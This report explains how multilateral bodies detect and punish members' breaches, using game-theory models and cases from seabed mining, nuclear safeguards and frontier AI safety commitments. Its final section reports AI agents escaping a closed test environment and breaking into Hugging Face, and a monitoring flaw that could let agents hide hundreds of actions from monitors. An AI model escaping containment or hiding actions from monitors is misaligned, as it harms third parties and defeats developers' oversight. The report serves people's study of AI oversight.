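# How Multilateral Bodies Enforce Shared Safety Commitments on Their Members

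## Bodies, members and why members break shared commitments

Multilateral bodies are organisations through which parties with no common superior make decisions together and agree to keep them. Examples include the World Trade Organization (WTO) for trade between states, FIFA for football, and the International Seabed Authority for mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Hardly any of these bodies have police or soldiers. When a member starts to lose money or national advantage because of a common decision, the body must enforce it through inspection, rulings, public criticism, loss of votes, exclusion from a market or tournament, fines, and occasionally a takeover of the member's own administration. These methods have drawn attention in artificial intelligence (AI), where frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made safety promises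 while competing hard with one another.

### Three kinds of body

An organisation of states has governments as members and usually rests on a treaty. Every party to the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for instance, belongs automatically to the Seabed Authority. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 172 member states and a few other members, including the European Union. An Assembly of all members sets general policy, a Council of 36 elected members supervises how the rules work in practice, and a Legal and Technical Commission reviews what the mining companies do. The United States has never joined the convention.

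In a federation of national organisations, each member represents one country, or part of one, in some activity. FIFA's members are 211 national football associations. Party internationals, such as the Socialist International, bring together like-minded political parties from many countries. Governments are not members of these federations, although a government may fund the national organisation, choose its officials or put pressure on it. Sports federations have considerable power over their members because they own the competitions the members want to enter. Party internationals have less power, since a party that wins elections at home loses little if the international expels it.

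Some bodies are associations of companies in the same industry. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada in 1985, is a long-running example. Members compete with each other, fund the association and can usually leave at short notice. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on, even when they have good reasons.

### When a treaty has to reach a company

Treaties generally bind states, but much of the conduct that a safety treaty would need to control is by companies. Each member state therefore has to apply the treaty's rules to its companies through its own law.

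Seabed mining shows what the second step requires of a state. A company may explore or mine under the convention only if a member state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. Judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted that phrase as a duty of conduct in their advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The state must use adequate means and its best efforts, which lawyers call due diligence, but it does not have to guarantee that the company complies. If it has passed suitable laws and taken reasonably appropriate administrative measures, it is not liable for damage the company causes. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, and it can tighten as scientific knowledge grows.

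This is a compromise between holding a state responsible for every violation by anyone under its jurisdiction and not holding it responsible for private conduct at all. A company can still break the rules while its sponsoring state keeps all its commitments, and then no member state is in breach. The Seabed Authority narrows this gap by also signing a contract with each company, so it can pursue the company directly.

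The rules against foreign bribery reach companies by the same route. As Stephan recounts in *Regulatory Competition and Anticorruption Law*, the United States was alone for more than two decades in punishing companies under its jurisdiction for bribing foreign officials. From 1998, commitments under a convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, meant that several governments might police the same conduct. Until other governments act, a company whose home state forbids bribes may lose contracts to competitors whose home states do not.

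### Commitments and their enforcement

A commitment is a rule or promise that members share, and a breach is conduct by a member that breaks it. Some commitments are legally binding under a treaty, a contract or the statutes of an association. Others are voluntary, meaning that the member has announced what it will do but has accepted no legal duty to do it. A voluntary commitment can become binding. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a non-binding statement that states should not wait for full scientific certainty before preventing serious environmental damage. The International Seabed Authority wrote that principle into its exploration regulations, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that this made it an obligation for states that sponsor exploration.

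A binding commitment is not always enforced. Many treaties bind their parties but set no penalty for a breach, while an association may expel a company for ignoring a code that no court would uphold. Enforcement is everything that the body or its other members do to make a member lose more than it gains from a breach, and a sanction is a penalty they impose for a breach.

Dispute settlement, in which a panel or court decides who is in the right, is separate from enforcement. At the WTO, for example, the Dispute Settlement Body can find that a member has broken trade rules and can set a ceiling on retaliation if the member does not change course. The complaining state must then impose the trade measures itself, and it may decide not to.

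Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, gave the name "outcasting" to penalties of this sort, which deny a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership without physical force. They argue that legal systems have long managed without police, in answer to critics who hold that international law is not really law because no international police enforce it. In medieval Iceland, for example, private individuals carried out sentences of outlawry, mainly by refusing to deal with the outlaw. Modern bodies sometimes withhold benefits themselves. The assembly of the World Health Organization, for instance, may suspend the vote and services of a state that does not pay its dues. More often, bodies leave this to their members, as the WTO does.

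The penalty also has to suit the harm. A state hurt by an illegal tariff can respond with its own tariff, but making more ozone-destroying chemicals is not a useful response to a state that makes them. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts those chemicals, therefore lets its parties suspend an offender's trading rights, and every other party must then refuse that trade. Safety commitments resemble the ozone rules because a member that retaliated in kind would have to behave unsafely itself.

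Hathaway and Shapiro describe four limits of outcasting. Exclusion has little effect on a member that gets little from cooperation, such as Burma, which by 2011 was so isolated that few benefits remained to withdraw. It is hard to use against a powerful member, because the other members also lose that member's contribution. It fails when nobody can detect the breach. It is weaker when the benefit at stake is a permission, because a determined outcast may go ahead without it, whereas members can withhold trade or a service by their own decision alone.

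### The gain from breaching alone

A member may benefit from a commitment but benefit even more by breaking it. For example, suppose members A and B have agreed to a burdensome safety rule. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaches** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

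Both members prefer joint compliance to joint breach, which is why they signed. But if B complies, A gets 3 points by complying and 5 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by breaching. A therefore does better by breaching whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both breach and get 1 point each. This is a prisoners' dilemma. A penalty of more than 2 points that was certain to follow any breach would make compliance the better choice. Whether a less certain penalty can do the same depends partly on how long the members expect to keep dealing with each other.

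Some commitments don't have this problem. If a member that breached alone got 2 instead of 5, neither member would gain by breaching while the other complied, and each would need only some confidence that the other meant to comply. Many technical standards are like this, so they need coordination more than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelled tariff treaties as a prisoners' dilemma. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. In their model, as tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits, so deeper treaties need heavier punishments. With invented numbers like those in the table above, a shallow version of the safety rule might give each member 1.5 for joint compliance and a lone breacher 1.6. Cooperation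 is then worth 0.5 to each member, and cheating adds only 0.1. In the table, cooperation is worth 2 and cheating adds another 2.

Their opponents were scholars they called the managerial school, with Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes prominent among them. These scholars held that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and that most failures come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that nobody controls. They thought members need clearer rules, technical help and more openness, and that punishment mostly does harm. Downs and colleagues agreed that states mostly comply but doubted what this proved. They compared it to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after losing three-quarters of its rehearsals, because it has switched to easier pieces. States also choose which commitments to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating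 a treaty they expect to be broken.

The objection is strong but hard to test, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues call their estimates of depth crude. Some breaches are surely the muddles that the managerial school describes, and punishing a member for those would achieve little. But members' compliance with an undemanding commitment is poor evidence that they would keep a demanding one.

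### Commercial and national motives

The extra gain from a breach can be commercial or national. A company that skips an expensive test saves the cost, may reach customers before its competitors, and has progress to show its investors. A state's reasons include military security, sovereignty (here, an unwillingness to let outsiders decide for it), and pressure from voters or industries at home that want what the body forbids. A fine set above the likely profit may therefore deter a company, but a government that believes its security is at stake may still choose to pay it.

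Seabed mining now involves both motives. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority; Nauru sponsors one and Tonga the other. The Authority has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines, as Mongabay reported in *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). In March 2025 the firm's American subsidiary announced it would apply for a mining permit under US law. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

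The American government took the other side. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, issued a rule that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. NOAA presented the rule as part of the administration's "America First" agenda, and only US citizens and companies can benefit. The American subsidiary applied the day after the rule came out, asking for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, up from about 25,000. Part of that area overlaps with the sister companies' contracts from the Authority.

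NOAA later certified the exploration application, and conservation groups sued over its secrecy, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Investors seem to like the American route. On 9 November 2026, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares were up 13% that morning, Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

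A sponsoring state may also have a financial stake. Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining, says Nauru's government will receive payments if the American subsidiary mines outside the Authority's system. If that is right, a state with a duty to police its contractor would earn money from conduct it is supposed to prevent.

Whether anyone has committed a breach remains open. The International Seabed Authority began an inquiry in July 2025, and all 21 contractors replied that nothing put them at risk of non-compliance. In March 2026 its Council reminded sponsoring states of their due-diligence duties in *Decision of the Council relating to the report* (2026), which adds that singling out a contractor for closer attention is not a finding against it. The two subsidiaries sued over the procedure in June. ITLOS ruled on 18 July that the inquiry could continue if it respected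 their right to due process, and in the same month the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored company's contract for five years on the ground that it met the criteria for renewal, as Mongabay reported. Ending the contract might not have stopped the mining, because a sister company with an American permit could still send ships to the same stretch of seabed, at some legal risk in other countries.

Governments sometimes order a member to break its commitments. An investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency concluded in 2016 that Russia's Ministry of Sport had directed the manipulation of athletes' drug tests. A national sports organisation answers to both an international federation and its own government, and only the government can jail its officials.

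Frontier AI developers face both commercial and national pressure to break safety commitments. Training a leading model costs a great deal before it earns anything, investors expect a return, and a developer that drops a slow safety test can release its model ahead of a competitor that runs one. Home governments regard advanced models as a source of military and economic strength and fear that another country will take the lead. A breach could therefore please both a developer's shareholders and its government. The main international safety commitments that developers have signed, such as those of the 2024 Seoul summit, are voluntary. A binding treaty would apply to governments, which would then have to regulate the companies, even though they may want those companies to go faster.

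Whoever the member is, the body or its other members must first detect the conduct and then decide that it was a breach. They can then publicise the finding, withdraw some or all of the member's benefits of membership, charge it money, or intervene in how it runs its affairs. Many cases stop early. In July 2026, for example, a year after the Seabed Authority opened its inquiry, it had still not decided whether any contractor was in breach.

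## When a threatened penalty is enough to hold a member

A penalty that may never come can still deter a breach if it is large enough and the member expects to need the body for a long time. Game theorists usually study this with a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which the same members are repeatedly tempted to break their commitments. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that this one model has largely shaped work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. A simplified version shows when a threat works and what weakens it.

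### The condition for compliance

G is the member's one-time gain from a breach, and p is the probability that the body detects the breach and punishes it. F is the fine, and B is the value of membership in each period, say a year. The discount factor, d, measures how much the member cares about the future, on a scale from 0 to 1. At d = 0.9, ten points next year are worth nine points now.

A member that complies gets B this year and in every later year. The later years are worth dB + d²B + d³B and so on, which adds up to dB/(1 − d). A member that breaches also gets B this year, plus G. With probability p it then pays the fine and loses all the later benefits. Otherwise it keeps them. So it complies if

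G ≤ p[F + dB/(1 − d)]

Take invented values of 100 for the gain, 20 for the fine and 10 for a year of membership.

| Discount factor (d) | Probability of punishment (p) | Value of future membership | Expected penalty | The member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 90 | 55 | breaches |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 90 | 104.5 | complies |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 10 | 28.5 | breaches |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the body must punish about 91% of breaches to deter this member. The threat of losing membership provides most of the deterrence, since the fine accounts for only 19 of the 104.5 points. A body that could catch only half of all breaches would need a fine of 110 to deter the same member.

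The formula assumes that expulsion is permanent and that an undetected member goes back to complying. The second assumption matters less, because if the same gain were available every year, a member that planned to breach until caught would face exactly the same threshold. Permanence matters a lot. Readmitting the offender after three years would cut the lost benefits from 90 points to about 24, and the expected penalty in the middle row to about 42. The formula also assumes that the body can't take back the gain and that the other members comply whatever happens.

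### A member that expects a decisive lead

In the bottom row of the table, better detection alone would not deter the member, because even if punishment were certain, it would lose only 30 points and gain 100. With detection at 95%, the fine would have to rise from 20 to about 95 to deter it.

A patient member can behave like an extremely impatient one, with a discount factor of 0.5, if it sees an even chance each year that membership will become worthless. A frontier AI developer that expects a decisive lead soon is in roughly this position. Once it is far ahead, it may no longer need its competitors' cooperation or the body's approval, so the threat of losing them has little force now. The gain from the breach is also larger, and a fine would arrive when the developer could most easily pay it. A developer that wrongly expects such a lead is just as hard to deter, because it acts on what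 it expects.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. In each round, players choose safe or unsafe development. The safe choice costs 1 point and moves a player one step forward, while the unsafe choice moves the player one and a half steps. Each round has a prize of 4 points, and winning the race earns 100. After the fifth round, the game has a one-in-five chance of ending each time. At that point, even a player who won every remaining round could expect only 16 more points from the round prizes, far less than the 100 for winning the race.

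The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the payoffs, and it can be lower than 91%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back their AI development but could each try to advance in secret. In one worked example, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. The paper's formula implies that cutting this to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. The countries must also pay for the monitoring, and if it costs too much they will not join.

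The other approach is to shrink the gain from defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. If equipment built into AI chips could verify compliance almost in real time, a defector would have to complete any decisive action very quickly, perhaps within hours. Such equipment might not work, but if it did, a head start of hours would be worth much less than one of a year.

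### Why members hesitate to punish

The probability p is the chance that a breach is both detected and punished, and punishment is often the less certain of the two. Suppose the body detects 95% of breaches but its members carry out the penalty only half the time. The expected penalty in the middle row then falls from 104.5 to about 52, and the member breaches.

Members hesitate to impose sanctions because sanctions hurt them too. A state that restricts trade with an offender hurts its own importers and exporters, and a body that expels a member loses that member's dues and cooperation. Sanctions make future breaches less likely, which benefits every member, including those that took no part. Suppose each of ten members must give up 3 points to take part in a sanction, and each one's effort is worth 1 point to every member. If all ten take part, each gives up 3 points and gets 10. A member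 that stays out saves 3 points and loses only 1, so punishing a breach is a second prisoners' dilemma, on top of the one over whether to comply.

The naval arms treaty that the main powers signed in Washington in the 1920s shows the result. As Downs and colleagues recount, Japan broke the treaty's limits systematically and often in secret; one of its cruisers was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of these breaches. American officials knew of some and suspected others, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

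Some leaders prefer weak penalties from the start. Downs and colleagues argue that in trade, a leader knows some industry will one day offer a great deal of political support in return for illegal protection. Leaders therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when they badly want to. A government that expects to want an exception for its own AI developers would have the same reason to keep penalties low.

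Permanent expulsion can also fail as a threat because, after a breach, the offender and the other members may all be better off if the breach is forgiven and they start cooperating again. A member that foresees this will not believe that its future benefits are at risk.

### Barrett's self-enforcing agreements

The economist Scott Barrett used two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) to examine what members can achieve when no outsider enforces their agreement. In both models, treaties do little good when many countries share a resource. He gave a numerical example of the first model in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

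In the model, countries are identical, and each gains the same amount from every unit of pollution that any country cuts. The cost to a country rises with the square of its own cut. Countries that sign the treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while every other country chooses the cut that is best for itself. Countries can join or leave freely. If one leaves, the remaining signatories make smaller cuts because their cuts now benefit fewer members. This reduction is the only punishment for leaving, and it is believable because it is in the remaining signatories' own interest.

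With ten countries and no treaty, each gets 3,800 points. If all ten cooperated fully, each would get 20,000. But a country that left the full agreement would get 32,600, because the other nine would still be making large cuts and it would avoid most of the burden of making its own. Countries therefore gain by leaving until only three signatories remain. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining them and 6,200 by staying out. The three-member treaty raises the total for all ten countries from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

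The number three depends on the formulas used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, Barrett found stable treaties of every size, from none of the countries to all of them. He found more consistently that a treaty with many members holds together only when full cooperation would add little to what countries do anyway.

Barrett's second model repeats the game. If any breach ended cooperation forever, any number of countries with a discount factor of at least 0.5 could sustain full cooperation. Barrett rejected this solution because the countries would renegotiate, and allowed only punishments that the others would still want to carry out after a breach. In one application in the FAO report, rich countries pay poorer ones to protect species. No more than three donors could sustain full cooperation under the values that made it most worthwhile, a gain of about 1,823 points for 20 donors,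 but 71 could when it was worth only 0.02 points.

These results are more encouraging for AI than for the climate in one respect. Only a few companies and governments can develop frontier models, and in Barrett's first model all members of a group of three would sign. But the model does not include the competitive gain from leaving a safety agreement. A developer that leaves may overtake those that stay, as well as benefiting from their restraint the way a country that leaves his pollution treaty benefits from the others' cuts.

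In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) later applied the argument to global warming. He wrote that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, because severe penalties for members give countries a reason not to join. Trade restrictions could do both, as those in the ozone treaty were meant to, but he warned that strong ones might lack credibility and legitimacy.

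### Help or punishment

This section has so far assumed that breaches are deliberate, but Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, gave examples that they believed were not. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met the duty to report their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries. An expert group found that they lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data, so a fine would not have produced the figures.

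Another example from Chayes and Chayes involves unclear wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competitors, US officials arranged for the Japanese companies to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Whether this broke the rules was arguable. The example is awkward for the managerial school, though, because the Americans used the ambiguity on purpose.

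Chayes and Chayes also thought that bodies should aim for an acceptable level of compliance, much as highway police tolerate drivers slightly over the speed limit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a treaty limiting anti-missile systems did not allow it. The United States objected for years and tied the matter to progress on further arms agreements. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. Chayes and Chayes saw this as persuasion, in which the other side rebuts one excuse after another until the offender must either comply or openly defy the rule. The link to future agreements also gave the Soviet Union a material reason to comply.

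Tolerance was possible there because one radar did not threaten the basic bargain. Where a single breach might be decisive, as some AI developers and governments fear, the acceptable level of noncompliance would have to be far lower. Chayes and Chayes accept this in principle, since they say the level depends on what is at stake.

The opposing view, that members keep their commitments because the commitments require little of them, rests partly on a tariff model by Downs and colleagues. In the model, both states start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The penalty has to match what the cheater gains, which may be much more or much less than the harm to its victim.

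If this is right, demanding treaties without strong enforcement should be rare. Downs and colleagues looked at American arms agreements since 1945 and found that many required little. One of them, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. In trade, by contrast, penalties became more automatic as commitments grew deeper. The main counterexample is START, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40% but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues discount it because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been smaller than they looked. That may be true, but a critic could discount almost any successful treaty similarly.

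Their evidence on deliberate breaches is stronger. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, rich states that could afford to monitor their fishing fleets often did not, because they saw little reason to make their crews obey rules that others would ignore. In trade, governments broke GATT rules mainly to satisfy domestic industries. Some of the other side's cases also involve threats. Chayes and Chayes report that Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions. Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports after hints of similar sanctions, and after other governments suggested they might not hold their next meeting in Kyoto.

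Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Hardly anyone could check whether ships complied, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules in 1978 required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and that oil companies had changed sides under pressure from environmentalists. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The chance of detection (p) and the penalty (F) rose together, so the case can't show which mattered more. It does show that a rule about visible equipment can be much easier to enforce than a rule about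 conduct far from any inspector.

The two schools disagree less than they seem to. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A body needs to know whether a member is unable or unwilling to comply. Poor states can often argue with good reason that they are unable. A company that can afford to train a frontier model has a much weaker case, although it may fairly complain that a commitment is vague.

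### Graduated sanctions and later evidence

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages and associations that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations, often with little help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the lasting ones tended to use graduated sanctions. A first or minor offence brought a small, sometimes trivial, penalty, and repeated or serious offences brought heavier ones, up to exclusion. Offenders learned from the small penalty that they were being watched, and other members saw that cheats were noticed. A heavy fine on someone who had made a mistake, or broken a rule in an emergency, might only have caused resentment. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's design principles, which include graduated sanctions, generally well supported.

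Graduated sanctions are also easier to impose, since members will more readily agree to a small penalty than to an expulsion. They suit breaches that are small and likely to recur. If a late safety report saves a company 4 points and the body notices half of all late reports, a fine of 10 is enough. The same fine would not deter a breach that brings a one-time gain of 100, and there may be no second offence to punish more heavily. A body that expects both kinds of breach needs a small first penalty for ordinary lapses and a severe one, fixed in advance, for the few breaches that could be decisive.

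Later research gives some support to enforcement. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed the same dispute in American environmental law and concluded that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions, though he also wanted regulators to give companies more help. But national regulators can rely on courts, which international bodies mostly lack. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues pooled 224 studies and found that the main exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed likely to improve results. This favours Downs and colleagues, but governments that accept strong enforcement may be the ones that already meant to comply, and a comparison of existing treaties cannot fully separate that intention from the effect of enforcement.

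## Detecting a breach

A body can punish only the breaches it knows about. It usually starts with what members report about themselves, because they dislike letting outsiders into their factories, ministries and laboratories. The table lists detection methods from least to most intrusive.

| Method | Who supplies the evidence | What it can show | How a member can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The member | Conduct that the member measures and admits | Late, vague or false reports |
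| Peer review | Experts from other members | Weak rules and procedures | Choosing which papers and people the experts see |
| Whistleblowers | Current or former insiders | Secret conduct and the intent behind it | Confidentiality agreements, dismissal, threats |
| Scheduled inspection | The body's inspectors | Whether declared sites match the declaration | Keeping the activity at an undeclared site |
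| Challenge inspection | Inspectors sent at short notice to a suspect site | Undeclared activity in a particular place | Delay, closed rooms, refusal |
| Permanent presence | Resident inspectors, often with cameras | Changes as they happen | Limits on the areas, records and staff open to them |

Self-reporting costs little and works well when members have no reason to lie, but Soviet whaling fleets had a reason. From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, they killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere and reported about 2,700 to the International Whaling Commission, which set the catch limits. Soviet biologists who had kept the true figures released them in the 1990s, about twenty years after the last of these catches.

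Some bodies look for breaches through peer review. Under the OECD's bribery convention, experts from two other member states study a country's laws, then visit to interview prosecutors, officials and companies. The country may comment on their report but can't block it. Reviewers can discover that a government never prosecutes foreign bribery, but they will rarely uncover a particular bribe. Nuclear power operators review one another's plants in a similar way.

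Whistleblowers can reveal a bribe or the order to pay it, but the body must be able to follow up what they tell it. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) about organised doping in 2010, but WADA had no clear power to investigate until 2015. He and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, made the story public on German television in December 2014.

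Challenge inspections have rarely been used so far. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A false accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return, and the accused state may shield some rooms to protect unrelated secrets.

A permanent presence can work with little access if inspectors know what to look for. From 1988 to 2001, under a treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked vehicles leaving the gate that were large enough to carry a banned missile, so they did not need to roam the factory floor.

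### How nuclear inspectors check a state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines several of these methods in its system of safeguards. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them, and have agreed to let the IAEA check that they comply.

The state first declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that holds any. The plants keep ongoing accounts of this material, the state sends regular reports based on them, and inspectors check each building against its declared design.

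Material accounting comes next, and it resembles a shop's stocktaking. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg. If the measured stock is 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the instruments may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. That is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

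This method is less effective at large plants. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could lose up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and the loss could be mistaken for measurement error. More frequent stocktakes reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Inspectors check a state's accounts of its nuclear material by counting and weighing items, taking samples for laboratory analysis, and leaving seals and cameras to detect whether anyone later moves the material. The IAEA's traditional goal is to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year, because the uranium needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

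These checks test whether a declaration is correct, but it is harder to tell whether it is complete. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while it ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The IAEA learned of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the response. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its makers of centrifuge parts, its related research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to check for particles of nuclear material. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but a state may decline one. The IAEA can still request a special inspection of an undeclared place in that state, as it did in North Korea in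 1993, though North Korea refused.

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed IAEA cameras in June 2022. Inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where they went. The IAEA calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Even if inspectors regain access and count what they find, they can't reconstruct what happened in the meantime.

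After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended all cooperation with the IAEA. For months, the IAEA could not verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's Board has found both Iran and North Korea in breach of their safeguards agreements.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

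Inspectors can look for banned missiles at the factory gate, but a trained AI model is a computer file and doesn't have to pass through one. Much of the conduct that safety commitments cover also takes place on a company's own machines, long before a product is released. Until recently, outside organisations mostly tested finished models shortly before release.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of the finished model could not have caught this because the behaviour arose much earlier in development, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers. Apollo adds that many risks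 depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.

It proposes embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened them to bank supervisors in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round, and these examiners read internal records instead of relying on published accounts.

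AI evaluators have less power than bank examiners. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, the bank cannot choose who examines it, and the regulator can order it to change. An AI evaluator has only the access that the company grants by contract. Even bank supervisors do not always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its supervisors had spotted many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

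Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. OpenAI appears to have acted first, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, while Anthropic has so far only made the promise.

OpenAI had already run a trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and supplied their devices. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed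 those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Earlier terms were restrictive too. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier case, OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR did not change its conclusions (METR, 2025).

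The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack also had little time, with six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

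### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that OpenAI presented the work partly as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training by reward.

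| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
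| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, after redaction, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
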